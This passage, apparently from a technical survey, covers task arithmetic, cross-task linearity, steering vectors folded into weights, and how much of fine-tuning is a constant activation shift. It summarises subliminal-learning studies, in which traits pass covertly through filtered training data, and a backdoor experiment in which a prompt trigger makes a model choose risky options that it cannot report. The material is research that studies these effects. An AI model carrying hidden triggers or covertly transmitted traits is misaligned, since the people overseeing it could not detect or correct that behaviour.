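Here h_ℓ(θ) is the activation at layer ℓ of the model with weights θ. Suppose the two models' activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5). If the halfway model's activation is (0.3, 0.3), it has the right direction but is too short, so it meets the second condition but not the third.

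Linear mode connectivity usually fails for models fine-tuned on different tasks, because each model is good at its own task and often bad at the other's. Interpolating between their weights can still interpolate between their activations.

### The evidence for cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, tested this with two measures. The first is the cosine similarity between the mixed model's activation and the predicted activation, which is the mixture of the two models' activations. The second checks the length by projecting the mixed model's activation onto the predicted one and dividing the projection's length by the predicted length. A perfect score is 1, and the example above scores 0.6.

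The first experiments used small networks. One was pre-trained on upright handwritten digits and fine-tuned on digits rotated by 22.5 to 90 degrees. Another was pre-trained on five classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on other groups of five. On test images from both tasks, the cosine was close to 1 at every α tested, and so was the length ratio. The activations of the two fine-tuned models were clearly less similar to each other, so the result is not just due to the models being nearly identical.

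*SyMerge* (2024) separately tested CLIP for linear behaviour. It paired a CLIP model fine-tuned on SUN397, a scene dataset, with models for seven other tasks. The cosine similarity between the mixed model's output and the mixture of the two models' outputs stayed high, even when the models were mixed equally.

Cross-task linearity helps explain why averaging weights works. An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, so it has to run all of them. Averaging their weights instead gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Zhou and colleagues took 20 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different training settings and tried all 1,140 groups of three. Groups that made a more accurate ensemble also made a more accurate weight-averaged model. The averaged model's activations were close to the average of the separate models' activations at each layer,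 so it behaves roughly like an ensemble internally too.

### From averages to sums and negatives

Task arithmetic adds task vectors to a base model, which is not quite the same as averaging two models. Zhou and colleagues connect the two by noting that the merged model lies halfway between two more strongly edited ones:

h(θ0 + λ(τ1 + τ2)) ≈ ½h(θ0 + 2λτ1) + ½h(θ0 + 2λτ2)

They confirmed this for the smallest and largest CLIP models on all 28 pairs of the eight image tasks from 2022, and for T5 on 15 pairs of text tasks.

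However, this equation alone does not show that the two effects add. For that, the effect of 2λτ1 must also be twice the effect of λτ1, and likewise for τ2. A function of two weights shows the gap:

f = (θ1 + θ2)²

Let the base be (0, 0), with task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Along the line between the two fine-tuned models, θ1 + θ2 is always 1, so f is always 1 and interpolation is exact. But adding either task vector alone raises f from 0 to 1, while adding both raises it to 4 instead of the 2 that additivity would give. Subtracting the first task vector from the base also gives 1 instead of −1.

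Negation is the harder case because θ0 − λτ lies outside the segment between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and evidence from inside that segment does not show what happens beyond it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the base model's activations lie halfway between those of θ0 + λτ and θ0 − λτ. At λ = 0.4, they approximately did, in both CLIP models and in T5. This supports mild negation, but subtracting a whole task vector (λ = 1) moves the weights two and a half times as far.

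They also edited the activations to see whether the model could use the result. On the smallest CLIP model, they replaced the base model's activations after the ninth block with the average of two edited models' activations, then ran the base model's remaining blocks. It performed comparably on both tasks, whereas with either model's activations alone it could do only one. For negation, they computed the change a task vector made to the activations and subtracted it from the base model's activations at a late block of the largest CLIP model. As λ grew, accuracy on the target task dropped sharply, while accuracy on the pre-training task barely changed. Subtracting the task vector from the weights had a similar effect.

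This looks a lot like steering, but they computed the change they subtracted separately for each image, by running both models, rather than using a steering vector.

### Testing the changes themselves

The cosine between whole activations can be high even when the changes in activation don't add up, because most of the activation comes from the base model. Suppose the base activation is (10, 0) and two weight changes should each add (0, 1), so the predicted activation is (10, 2). If the merged model loses both changes and its activation is (10, 0), the cosine with the prediction is still 0.98.

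The comparison with a baseline is of limited help, because a halfway model can score well on it even after losing both shifts. If the shifts are small, equally long, and at right angles to each other and to the base activation, then, measured by 1 minus the cosine, such a model is about four times closer to the predicted average than the two fine-tuned models are to each other.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, use a stricter test. They subtract the base model's activations, then compare the shift in the merged model with the sum of the separate shifts. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and translation. When merging two models, they used coefficients from 0.2 to 1.

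The full models were clearly non-linear, but single layers, attention units and MLPs were close to linear, both for one task vector at different strengths and for sums of two or three task vectors. In the tests of single parts, the original and changed versions received the same input. In a running model, each layer receives activations that earlier layers have changed, so small departures from linearity can accumulate. Dai and colleagues use the near-linearity of the parts by choosing separate merging coefficients for each part. Their method needs only 30 examples per task and gave better merged models than plain task arithmetic.

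One can also measure the failure to add directly. Run the same prompt through four models: the base, one with each weight change, and one with both. Then compute

I = h_both − h_1 − h_2 + h_base

at each layer. This cross term is zero exactly when the shifts add. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured it at the last token of the prompt in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using LoRAs for six tasks. The cosines between whole activations were between 0.93 and 0.98. At the layers where Zhu later removed the cross term, it was 1.5% to 14% as long as the activation itself.

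The four activations nearly cancel, so rounding error can distort the small cross term that remains. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic accounted for 75–90% of the new cross term that each block first appeared to create. Zhu repeated those calculations with 32-bit numbers.

About 69% of the cross term each block passed on came from earlier blocks, and the block itself added the rest. Late blocks also enlarged the cross term they received by about 8% each, a rate that would double it in nine blocks. This fits the finding that single layers are nearly linear but whole models are not.

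Removing the cross term early in the network had little effect because later blocks rebuilt it. After removal at the third or eighth of 28 blocks, it returned to about 99% of its original size and nearly its original direction by the end of the network. Removing it later worked better for some pairs. Removal at block 25 reduced the non-additive part of the output by 56% for the merge of code and safety, but slightly increased that part for the merge of code and mathematics.

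### Additive merges can still fail

Zhu concludes that the two separate shifts cause the damage in bad merges, and that their sum is harmful even without the cross term. In merges that had collapsed, removing the cross term from the final activations did not change the score on coding prompts. In a 7-billion-weight model, removing it recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. The conclusion agrees with the earlier example of a linear model in which one task vector changed the other task's output by half.

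Better merging methods did not make the activations more additive either. None of the four Zhu compared reduced the measured interference in the output, and TIES roughly doubled it. In the smaller model's collapsed merges, TIES had the highest interference and the best behaviour, although this pattern did not appear in the larger model. Additivity makes the result of a merge easier to predict, but does not necessarily make it good.

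Zhou and colleagues argue that cross-task linearity roughly implies weight disentanglement, but their theorem proves only part of this. They assume that if cross-task linearity holds between models A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. They then show that the merged model's output is approximately a sum of functions, each of which depends on one task vector. Disentanglement also requires each function to have no effect on the other tasks' inputs, which the theorem does not guarantee.

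### Why activations interpolate

Pre-training seems to matter most. Zhou and colleagues varied the pre-training of a small image network from 0 to 20 passes through the data, and the activations interpolated better with longer pre-training. The length of fine-tuning had less effect. Making the fine-tuning data more like the pre-training data also helped, but making the two fine-tuning tasks more like each other made little difference.

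Their theoretical explanation uses curvature and distance. For a single output f, expanding around the base model gives

|f(θ_α) − αf(θ1) − (1 − α)f(θ2)| ≤ ½α(1 − α) C ‖θ1 − θ2‖² + smaller terms

where C bounds the curvature of f at the base. The first-order terms cancel, because they interpolate exactly. What remains is small if the function is nearly flat or if the two models are close together.

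They tested the formula on small networks fine-tuned on the same image dataset with different settings. Curvature and squared distance together explained about 90% of the variation in the interpolation error, compared with 78% for curvature alone and 84% for distance alone. In this test f was the loss, so the result only indirectly supports the explanation for activations.

Cross-task linearity is compatible with the finding that CLIP fine-tuning does not stay in the linear regime, because the two concern different approximations. The linearised model uses the slope at the base, while cross-task linearity is a relation between real models and involves no derivative. In the example f = (θ1 + θ2)², the slope at the base is zero, so the linearised model predicts no change, yet interpolation between the two fine-tuned models is exact.

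### Turning added weights into added vectors

If the activations respond almost linearly to the strengths of several weight changes, one should be able to replace each weight change with a vector. The expansion from the previous section, which Kunda and colleagues call first-order steering, does this for LoRAs. With the strengths s1, s2 and so on collected in a vector s, it reads

h′(x, s) = h(x) + J(x)s + remainder

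J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one column per behaviour. By the chain rule, column k is a linear function of ΔWk, the weight change for behaviour k, so adding two weight changes adds their columns. This applies the reasoning behind the linearised model of outputs to a hidden layer. Averaging J(x) over many prompts gives a matrix A whose columns are the steering vectors. To combine behaviours, one multiplies each steering vector by its strength and adds the results to h, which gives h + As.

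The first error arises because the activation changes nonlinearly with the strengths s, and the second because J(x) differs from its average A from prompt to prompt. Both depend on second derivatives of the activation, which are entries of its Hessian with respect to x and s together. The block with two derivatives in s controls the first error, and the block with one derivative in x and one in s controls the second. The size of the whole Hessian bounds the size of each block, so making it small would reduce the bounds on both errors.

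### Additive does not mean constant

The two blocks need not be small together. Take a single linear layer:

h = (W + s1ΔW1 + s2ΔW2)x

The second derivatives of a linear layer's output in the strengths are all zero, so there is no curvature error. But the mixed second derivatives, in one strength and one input, are the entries of ΔW1 and ΔW2, so they are all zero only if the weight changes are zero.

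The next table separates the two properties, using a single-number activation that equals x in the base model. Each cell gives the shifts from the first change alone, the second alone, and both together, all at strength 1.

| Activation | Shifts for x = 1 | Shifts for x = 3 | Additive? | Constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + (s1 + s2) | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | yes | yes |
| x + (s1 + s2)x | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 6 | yes | no |
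| x + (s1 + s2)² | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 4 | no | yes |
| x + (s1 + s2)²x | 1, 1, 4 | 3, 3, 12 | no | no |

Two fixed steering vectors with adjustable strengths can reproduce only the first row. The second row, the linear layer, would pass every test of cross-task linearity perfectly. Those tests compare different models on the same input, so they cannot detect whether the shift changes from one input to the next.

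In the third row, each change alone could be matched by its own fixed vector, but the sum of the two vectors would give 2 instead of 4. Matching the combined change would require an extra vector.

### Training the merge to be easier to steer

HeRD-Merging, also from Kunda and colleagues, tries to reduce both errors by changing how the LoRAs are merged. For two behaviours, the update at each matrix becomes

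ΔW(s) = s1ΔW1 + s2ΔW2 + η s1s2 R

where R is a learned low-rank matrix and η, between 0 and 1, sets its size. With three behaviours, there is one such correction for each pair and one for all three.

Training has two stages. In the first, η is 1 and gradient descent trains R towards a target model whose log-probabilities, before normalisation, shift by the sum of the shifts that the separate LoRAs cause. In the second, R stays fixed and an optimiser chooses η to balance four aims: matching that target, reducing the curvature relative to the slope, reducing the variation across prompts, and keeping the correction small. Fixing R avoids the computation needed to train it through second derivatives.

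The product s1s2 has zero slope when both strengths are zero, so a first-order expansion in s omits R and gives the same steering vectors as ordinary task arithmetic. Kunda and colleagues instead expand the activation in the weight change ΔW, which gives each correction its own steering vector, multiplied by the product of the strengths. Three behaviours therefore have seven vectors: one for each behaviour, one for each pair and one for all three together. The correction's vector is the extra vector needed in the third row of the table.

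The correction also disappears when only one behaviour is active, so HeRD-Merging can help only with combinations and cannot make a single LoRA's effect more constant across prompts. HeRD-Merging averaged 46.4% on behavioural control over single behaviours and combinations, compared with 42.6% for vectors from plain task arithmetic.

### The choice of starting point

First-order steering takes all its derivatives at the base model, where every task vector starts, but the derivative may differ once another weight change is present. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested this on model outputs. They added a fifth of the task vector for B to a model already fine-tuned on task A, recorded how its outputs changed on A's inputs, and tried to predict that change from a derivative.

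In the smallest CLIP model, the derivative at the model fine-tuned on A predicted the real change with an average cosine of 0.95, compared with only 0.12 for the derivative at the base model. If the effects of the two task vectors were strictly additive, adding a little of B would have the same effect with or without A, and both predictions would be about equally good.

Even if cross-task linearity holds approximately, the direction of B's effect on A's inputs can change completely. That effect may be small compared with the whole activation, so the overall cosine similarity can stay high.

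How far the weights moved back along A's task vector mattered most, not their overall distance from the fine-tuned model. Moving the weights just as far in a random direction, instead of back to the base, still gave a cosine of 0.945. In the fine-tuning runs that Hidekel and Raviv tracked, the direction of B's effect changed by more than 45 degrees within roughly the first twenty steps. It had almost stopped changing by step 50, when the weights had covered only about a fifth of their final distance.

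Hidekel and Raviv used such derivatives to adjust the coefficients of an existing merge of six tasks. The adjustment raised accuracy by 3.1 points when they took the derivatives at the merged model, but lowered it by 3.8 points when they took them at the base model.

The base was a better starting point for language models fine-tuned with LoRA, the kind that first-order steering uses. In small trials on Pythia models, derivatives at the base gave a cosine of 0.23 to 0.68 with 410 million weights and about 0.53 with 1.4 billion. Derivatives at the fine-tuned model gave 0.92 and at least 0.97, respectively. RoBERTa, an older language model, scored only 0.11 at the base. These figures measure side effects on another task's inputs, and a steering vector might be more accurate on prompts where its own behaviour is wanted. But they suggest that vectors computed at the base become less reliable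 as one combines more behaviours.

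## Can a steering vector be written into the weights?

First-order steering turns weight changes into vectors. Writing a steering vector into the weights is useful too, because otherwise one has to add it again on every run, and fast inference software usually expects an unmodified forward pass. Most models have no bias term where people steer, so the vector has to go into a weight matrix.

A matrix cannot add a constant exactly. It sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs, while a steering vector adds the same v to both. The natural approximation is a rank-one change

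ΔW = v kᵀ

which shifts the output by (k · x)v for an input x. This is the steering vector of variable strength from the earlier discussion of LoRA. It equals v only when k · x = 1, so one needs a k for which k · x is positive and roughly the same for every input the matrix is likely to receive. Much of the difference between the methods below lies in how they choose k.

Some other kinds of steering do fit into a matrix exactly. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) contrasts adding a constant with removing a direction. If d has length 1, then

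h → h − d(d · h)

removes everything the activation h contains along d. The shift is linear in h, so one gets the same result by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW. Amplifying a direction works in the same way, but it only scales what is already there and cannot introduce a feature that is absent. *WAQS* (2026) folds a more flexible kind of steering into the weights, in which the shift is a matrix times the activation plus a constant. The matrix part fits exactly, though a constant part would still need a bias.

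### Training-free task vectors

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues give a formula for writing a steering vector into a matrix. It uses three things:

- the steering vector s at the matrix's output, scaled to length 1 and written s̄
- the average input to the matrix, μ
- the singular value decomposition of the matrix, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The vᵢ are perpendicular input directions of length 1. W turns each vᵢ into an output direction uᵢ and stretches it by σᵢ. The weight change is

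ΔW = s̄ qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

So q serves as k. It gives more weight to the input directions that W stretches most, and the signs ensure that the average input gets a push towards s̄. One then adds αΔW to W.

For example, take W = diag(3, 1) and μ = (1, −2). The input directions are the two axes, with σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1. The average input is positive along the first axis and negative along the second, so q = (3, −1). Since q · μ = 3 + 2 = 5, the average input shifts by 5s̄, five times the unit steering vector.

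Perin and colleagues prove three properties of the formula.

**Norm matching.** ΔW has the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) as W. In the example, both norms are √10. This lets one use the same α in layers whose weights have different scales. A small α can have a big effect because all of ΔW's norm is in one direction. If a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W had equal singular values, its norm would be 64 times as large as each of them. A change with α = 0.04 would then stretch its one direction about 2.6 times as much as W does.

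The shift for the average input is a non-negative multiple of s̄, so the average shift is too. Individual inputs can still shift in the wrong direction, as the input (1, 4) does in the example, where q · x = −1.

**Linearity.** For a fixed μ, q does not depend on the steering vector, so adding the weight changes for two traits gives exactly the weight change for the sum of their unit steering vectors. Scaling the vectors to length 1 first also stops a long one from dominating the sum, a problem *ORBIT* found when adding ordinary steering vectors.

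Linearity is exact only if both traits share the same μ. Perin and colleagues estimate μ from the texts used to make each steering vector, so it differs between traits, and they acknowledge that composition is therefore only approximately linear. Suppose a second trait has μ = (1, 2), which gives q = (3, 1). On the first trait's average input, (1, −2), the second trait's push is 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 5 if both had used the first μ. In the team's tests, sums of two or three edits mostly suppressed the traits about as well as the separate edits did, or better.

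All three properties would still hold if q were replaced with μ, rescaled to the norm of W. In the example, this would even give a stronger push for the average input, about 7.1 instead of 5. The case for q therefore depends on the idea that an edit should follow the directions a matrix already uses, and on how well q works.

To make the steering vectors, the team wrote five system prompts that encourage a trait and five that discourage it, and combined them with 20 questions. They sampled ten answers to each combination and used a language model to filter out those that were incoherent or did not fit the instruction. They then edited only the attention output matrices in 6 to 17 consecutive layers, with α between 0.03 and 0.05.

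Since μ comes from these texts, the edits might fail on other inputs. But on tests of moral judgement, truthfulness and flattery from other datasets, 11 of 12 scores for Llama 3.1 8B moved in the intended direction.

### Editing the parts that already contribute

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the steering vector to find which parts of the model to change, and they edit each attention head and MLP neuron separately. They object that ordinary steering applies the same shift regardless of how the network produces a behaviour, even though the behaviour may depend on only a few attention heads or neurons.

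Their edit for a head with output matrix W is

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖

and v̂ is the steering vector v scaled to length 1. With this choice of k̂, the edit's strength is proportional to v · Wx, which measures how far the head already pushes along v for the input x. Substituting k̂ shows that ΔW is a multiple of v̂v̂ᵀW. The edit therefore has the same form as removing or amplifying a direction, but with a different strength for each head. For an MLP neuron, whose input is a single number, it adds a multiple of v̂ to the neuron's output weights.

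The strength λ depends on the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Here ρ limits the total amount of editing, and α, which is not the steering strength, controls how many components stay unchanged. The edit strengthens components that usually push along v and weakens those that usually push against it. A component does not change if its |g| is below the threshold ρα.

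The previous example shows how much this can differ from a training-free task vector. With W = diag(3, 1) and μ = (1, −2), the average output is (3, −2). For v = (1, 0), g is 0.83, so the component gets a strong edit. For v = (0.6, 0.8), g is 0.06, so a threshold of 0.1 would leave the component unchanged. The method of Perin and colleagues gives the average input the same push of 5 in both cases.

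Sun and colleagues' edits concentrate on the relevant components, so the strengths of the edits show where those components are. The edits for refusing harmful requests and for truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, while those for shortening a model's reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. However, the cosine and the threshold are not linear in v, so the edits for two traits do not generally add up to the edit for the sum of their steering vectors. Each edit also only scales an existing contribution, so it cannot affect v through a component that does not already write along v.

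### From a prompt to a weight change

One can also ask which weight change would have the same effect as a prompt, rather than a steering vector. Dherin and colleagues give an exact answer for one token at a time.

In a transformer block, a prompt can affect a later token only through attention. Let a be the attention output at that token without the prompt, including the residual stream that attention adds to, and a + δ the output with it. If W is the first matrix of the MLP, the MLP receives Wa without the prompt and W(a + δ) with it. To get the second result without the prompt, one needs a weight change that turns a into Wδ. The smallest such change is

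ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

since multiplying it by a gives Wδ. It again has the form v kᵀ, with v = Wδ and k = a/‖a‖², so that k · a is exactly 1.

This corrects only what goes through the MLP. The residual stream also carries the attention output around the MLP, so one also has to add δ at the end of the block by changing a bias there. For this one token, that bias change is a steering vector. Making both changes in every block reproduces the effect of the whole prompt. When Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs agreed to about 10⁻⁶.

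The result is that a model with these weight changes and no prompt would compute the same thing as the original model with the prompt. The model's weights do not actually change when it reads a prompt. The equivalence also saves no computation, because finding δ requires running the model with the prompt.

The equivalent weight changes resemble those of real training in at least one simple case. Dherin and colleagues gave a regression transformer a series of examples in its prompt and calculated the equivalent weight change after each. They also fine-tuned a copy's MLP weights on the same examples. The error on new examples fell similarly with both methods, and the two kinds of weight change stayed closely aligned. They also write the changes as steps of gradient descent, but admit that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way.

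The difficulty is that both a and δ differ between tokens. Take W = diag(3, 1) again, and suppose that a prompt shifts the attention output by δ = (1, 0). For a token with a = (1, −2), the formula gives

ΔW = [0.6, −1.2; 0, 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Multiplying this by a gives (3, 0), which is Wδ, as required. But if a second token has a = (4, 2), the same weight change gives (0, 0), even if the prompt shifts that token by the same δ. In general, the change for one token has no effect on an input perpendicular to that token's a.

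### One change for every token

Mazzawi and colleagues look for a single change that works for all tokens approximately. They run the model on a set of examples with and without an instruction and record a and δ for each token. As with other steering vectors, the constant is the average of the δ's. For the matrix, they minimise the total squared error

Σ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖²

which gives

M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

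The inverse exists only if the attention outputs span every direction. If they don't, one can add a penalty on the size of M. The paper calls the constant a thought vector and the matrix a thought matrix.

This formula also answers the question of how best to write a constant into a matrix. If δ is the same for every token, M reduces to (Wδ)kᵀ, and k is the vector that brings k · a as close to 1 as possible, in the least-squares sense. For the two tokens above, k = (0.4, −0.3), which gives exactly 1 for both, and

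M = [1.2, −0.9; 0, 0]

reproduces the shift for both. A third token with a = (−1, 2) would spoil this. It is the opposite of the first token's a, so any matrix that shifts the first by (3, 0) shifts the third by (−3, 0). The best compromise then leaves an error.

M can also reproduce effects that are not constant. If the prompt's effect is linear, so that δ = Da for some matrix D, then M = WD reproduces it exactly. M cannot capture any other variation in the effect between tokens.

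Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, one layer at a time and in order. At each layer, they compared the original model run with the instruction and the edited model run without it, then corrected the difference. Gemma's MLP has no final bias that could be set to the constant thought vector, so they fitted a change to the MLP's last matrix that approximates the vector when multiplied by the activation.

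Most tasks used at most ten examples. The table compares the original model, which received the instruction, with the edited model, which did not.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrite toxic sentences (share still toxic) | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Translate French words (similarity to the right answer) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
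| Name a country's capital, or the reverse (accuracy) | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 32 invented dictionary entries (accuracy) | 100% | 91% |

The toxic sentences lost more of their meaning with the edited weights, scoring 62 instead of 68 for similarity to a reference rewrite. The arithmetic figure is the best of ten training steps, measured on 20 problems, so it may slightly overstate performance.

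The dictionary result depended heavily on wording. When the questions were phrased differently from the examples, accuracy fell from 91% to 43% with 32 entries and from 100% to 83% with four. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A least-squares fit makes M accurate for the attention outputs used in the fit but constrains it little for inputs in other directions. Dherin and colleagues had found in a one-layer regression model that fitting M to more examples, up to the 100 they tried, narrowed the gap between old and new inputs.

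### Training on a steered model's outputs

The methods so far calculate the weight change directly. Ordinary fine-tuning can also write a steering vector into the weights, even when nobody intends it to. The evidence comes from *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. For example, a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a copy fine-tuned on those numbers starts to prefer owls.

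Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the copy mainly learns a steering vector. Their basic experiment has three steps:

1. They give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats" and have it generate lists of numbers. This model is the teacher. They filter out any list with a possible connection to cats.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists, using a LoRA of rank eight.
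3. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, with no mention of cats.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of answers that named cats rose from 2% to 68%, averaged over six training runs.

They then computed two mean-difference vectors in the residual stream. The teacher's vector is the average change that the system prompt makes to the base model's activations. The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes, with a neutral system prompt. During training, the student's vector grew closer in direction to the teacher's. A student trained on ordinary number lists reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

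Vectors can point in similar directions without causing the behaviour, so Blank and colleagues tested whether each vector was sufficient to produce the trait and whether it was necessary.

| Vector | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | They steered the base model with it, without the system prompt. Students trained on the resulting numbers picked up the trait. | They removed it from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt. Almost nothing passed to the student. |
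| Student's | They added it to the base model's activations. The trait appeared without fine-tuning, though in Qwen more weakly than in the student. | They reset the student's activations along this direction to the base model's values. This removed over half of the trait. |

The tests also worked with program code and paraphrased text in place of numbers. In another version, the teacher was fine-tuned to prefer cats instead of being given a system prompt, and its student named cats 19% of the time. Adding the student's vector to the base model recovered 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

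For each test, the team selected the layer, the strength and the tokens from which to compute the vector, and the results depend on these choices. In the main test on Qwen, they took the student's vector from one layer and added it at every layer, so "a single steering vector" means a single direction, not necessarily a shift at one place in the network. They also say the vector does not account for the whole effect.

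A student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers. Adding the teacher's vector to Qwen at the marker that opens the model's turn lowered its prediction loss on the teacher's number lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the improvement from the system prompt. Training reinforces any weight change that produces a similar shift, and that shift also affects answers about animals.

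This explains two odd features of subliminal learning. First, the traits that do not transfer tend to be ones that a steering vector cannot bring out either. Across 16 animals, the success of direct steering had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly the student acquired the preference. Second, the trait does not pass between different models, because a vector's side effects on lists of numbers are specific to the model it came from. Qwen 2.5 models of four other sizes learned essentially nothing from the 7-billion-weight teacher's lists.

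### Vectors with no meaning

Blank and colleagues tested whether a steering vector must have a meaning for a student to learn it. Instead of giving the teacher a system prompt, they steered it with a vector while it wrote lists of numbers. Some vectors were for traits such as happiness or talking like a pirate, and others were random. For each vector, they trained students on the resulting lists.

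The students learned the random vectors too. For every vector tested, the cosine similarity between the student's average shift and the steering vector rose above 0.5 within the first 1,000 training steps. At a later layer, the students' activations had changed in a similar direction to a steered model's, and the students became better at predicting the steered text. But behaviour changed recognisably only for vectors with a strong meaning. The vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which had barely affected the steered model, produced an aligned shift in the weights but no clear change of style.

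These comparisons use averages, so they don't show how much the student's shift varies between inputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives a reason to expect that it does vary. Subliminal traits often disappeared when the evaluation prompt had a different context from the fine-tuning data, though the standard tokens around a chat message were sometimes enough to bring them out. A LoRA could plausibly behave this way because its effect on the activations depends on the input. The result would be harder to explain if the student had learned a perfectly constant shift.

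### When training does not write the vector

How the student is trained matters a lot. Under full fine-tuning, the students of steered teachers still learned an aligned shift, but the cosine similarity was sometimes little more than 0.3 and the traits were weaker. In the original experiment with system prompts, full fine-tuning transferred no preference in any of the three models Blank and colleagues tried. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks.

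The optimiser also affects whether a preference transfers. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Blank and colleagues found that training with Adam transferred the preference for cats but training with SGD did not, even when they adjusted the learning rates so that both reached a similar training loss.

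Blank and colleagues trace the failure to a small number of LoRA parameters with very large gradients. The gradients on the teacher's lists contain a weak but consistent component along the teacher's vector. Under SGD, the few large gradients dominate the updates, so this component has little effect. To test this, they froze the 10% of parameters with the smallest Adam scaling factors and trained the rest with SGD and one shared scaling factor. The preference for cats came back, so the student does not need Adam's exact scaling as long as something limits the outliers' updates. The dispute is not quite settled, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports subliminal learning with tuned SGD, which Blank and colleagues could not replicate.

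The steering-vector account does not cover every case of subliminal learning. Small image classifiers can also learn from seemingly irrelevant outputs of a teacher, and plain SGD is enough for this. Blank and colleagues found that such a student needed to change its weight matrices to learn. When it could change only its biases, which can add only constants, its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

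*Beyond Owls* (2026) finds a similar limit in language models when the teacher passes on a skill instead of a preference. In a task with counts from 0 to 10, a steering vector optimised for a single layer did better than a student with LoRA on all its matrices, but worse than one with LoRA only in attention. On counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher was never trained on, the attention-only student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model 0.0%. In another task, reproducing an arbitrary non-linear function, the steered model matched the student on whole numbers, the kind of input used in training, but did much worse on the values in between.

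## How much of fine-tuning is a constant shift of the activations?

Blank and colleagues found that fine-tuning can accidentally teach a model something close to a steering vector. To find out how common this is, one can replace a fine-tuned model's weight change with fixed vectors and measure how much of the new behaviour remains.

Researchers get the vectors in three ways. They average the changes that fine-tuning makes to the activations, fit vectors that make the base model's outputs match the fine-tuned model's, or train vectors directly on the task without using a fine-tuned model. Averaging and fitting test what a particular fine-tuned model has learned. Training on the task only shows that a constant shift can be enough to perform it, and the fine-tuned model may perform it differently.

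### A LoRA that acts like a steering vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* studies models that draw conclusions from facts scattered across their fine-tuning data. In one task, a model learns how far "City 12345" is from other cities, and can then give the city's real name. In another, the model learns the outputs of a function with a made-up name and has to describe the function. In a third, it learns to pick the risky option when given a choice, and has to identify this tendency in itself.

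The team trained LoRAs of rank 64 on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B. A LoRA on one matrix in one well-chosen layer did at least as well as LoRAs in every layer. On the city and function tasks, the LoRAs in every layer hardly generalised, probably because they overfitted.

To see what a single-layer LoRA does, the team compared the vectors it adds at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors were parallel or opposite, so the team tried to extract their common direction, either by taking the main axis along which they lie or by scaling each vector to length 1 and averaging them. They set the strength of the shift to the LoRA's average push along that direction.

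On the function task, the extracted vectors matched the LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well overall. Multiplying the vector for cautious behaviour by the matrix that turns activations into token scores gave top tokens that included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for cities and functions had no such obvious meaning.

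Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the LoRAs on all three tasks, although they pointed in quite different directions from the vector one would naively expect. But the team added them only at the codename's tokens for cities and functions, and only at the last token before the answer for risk. Choosing where to add the vector is a form of input dependence, which the researchers supplied by hand.

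In a fourth task, a backdoor, the model has to choose the risky option if a trigger appears in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. With the same vector added to the last token of every prompt, the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples, even though this seems impossible for a constant shift. The team tentatively suggests that the vector changes the last token's query so that attention picks up the trigger if there is one. When they restored the base model's queries at that token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working.

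This is only a partial success, because the model was also supposed to report that it had a backdoor, and it could not do so with either the vector or a LoRA. So we can't tell from this task whether a constant shift could produce that kind of self-knowledge.

### The shared part of a LoRA

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* tests the idea on a much larger scale, with rank-eight LoRAs on every matrix of 18 language models. It again splits what a LoRA adds at each matrix into the mean, which is the same for all inputs, and a remainder that varies with the input. Across 17 question-answering and classification tasks, the change in activations at a typical layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with its mean, and the mean accounted for 83% of the change's squared length.

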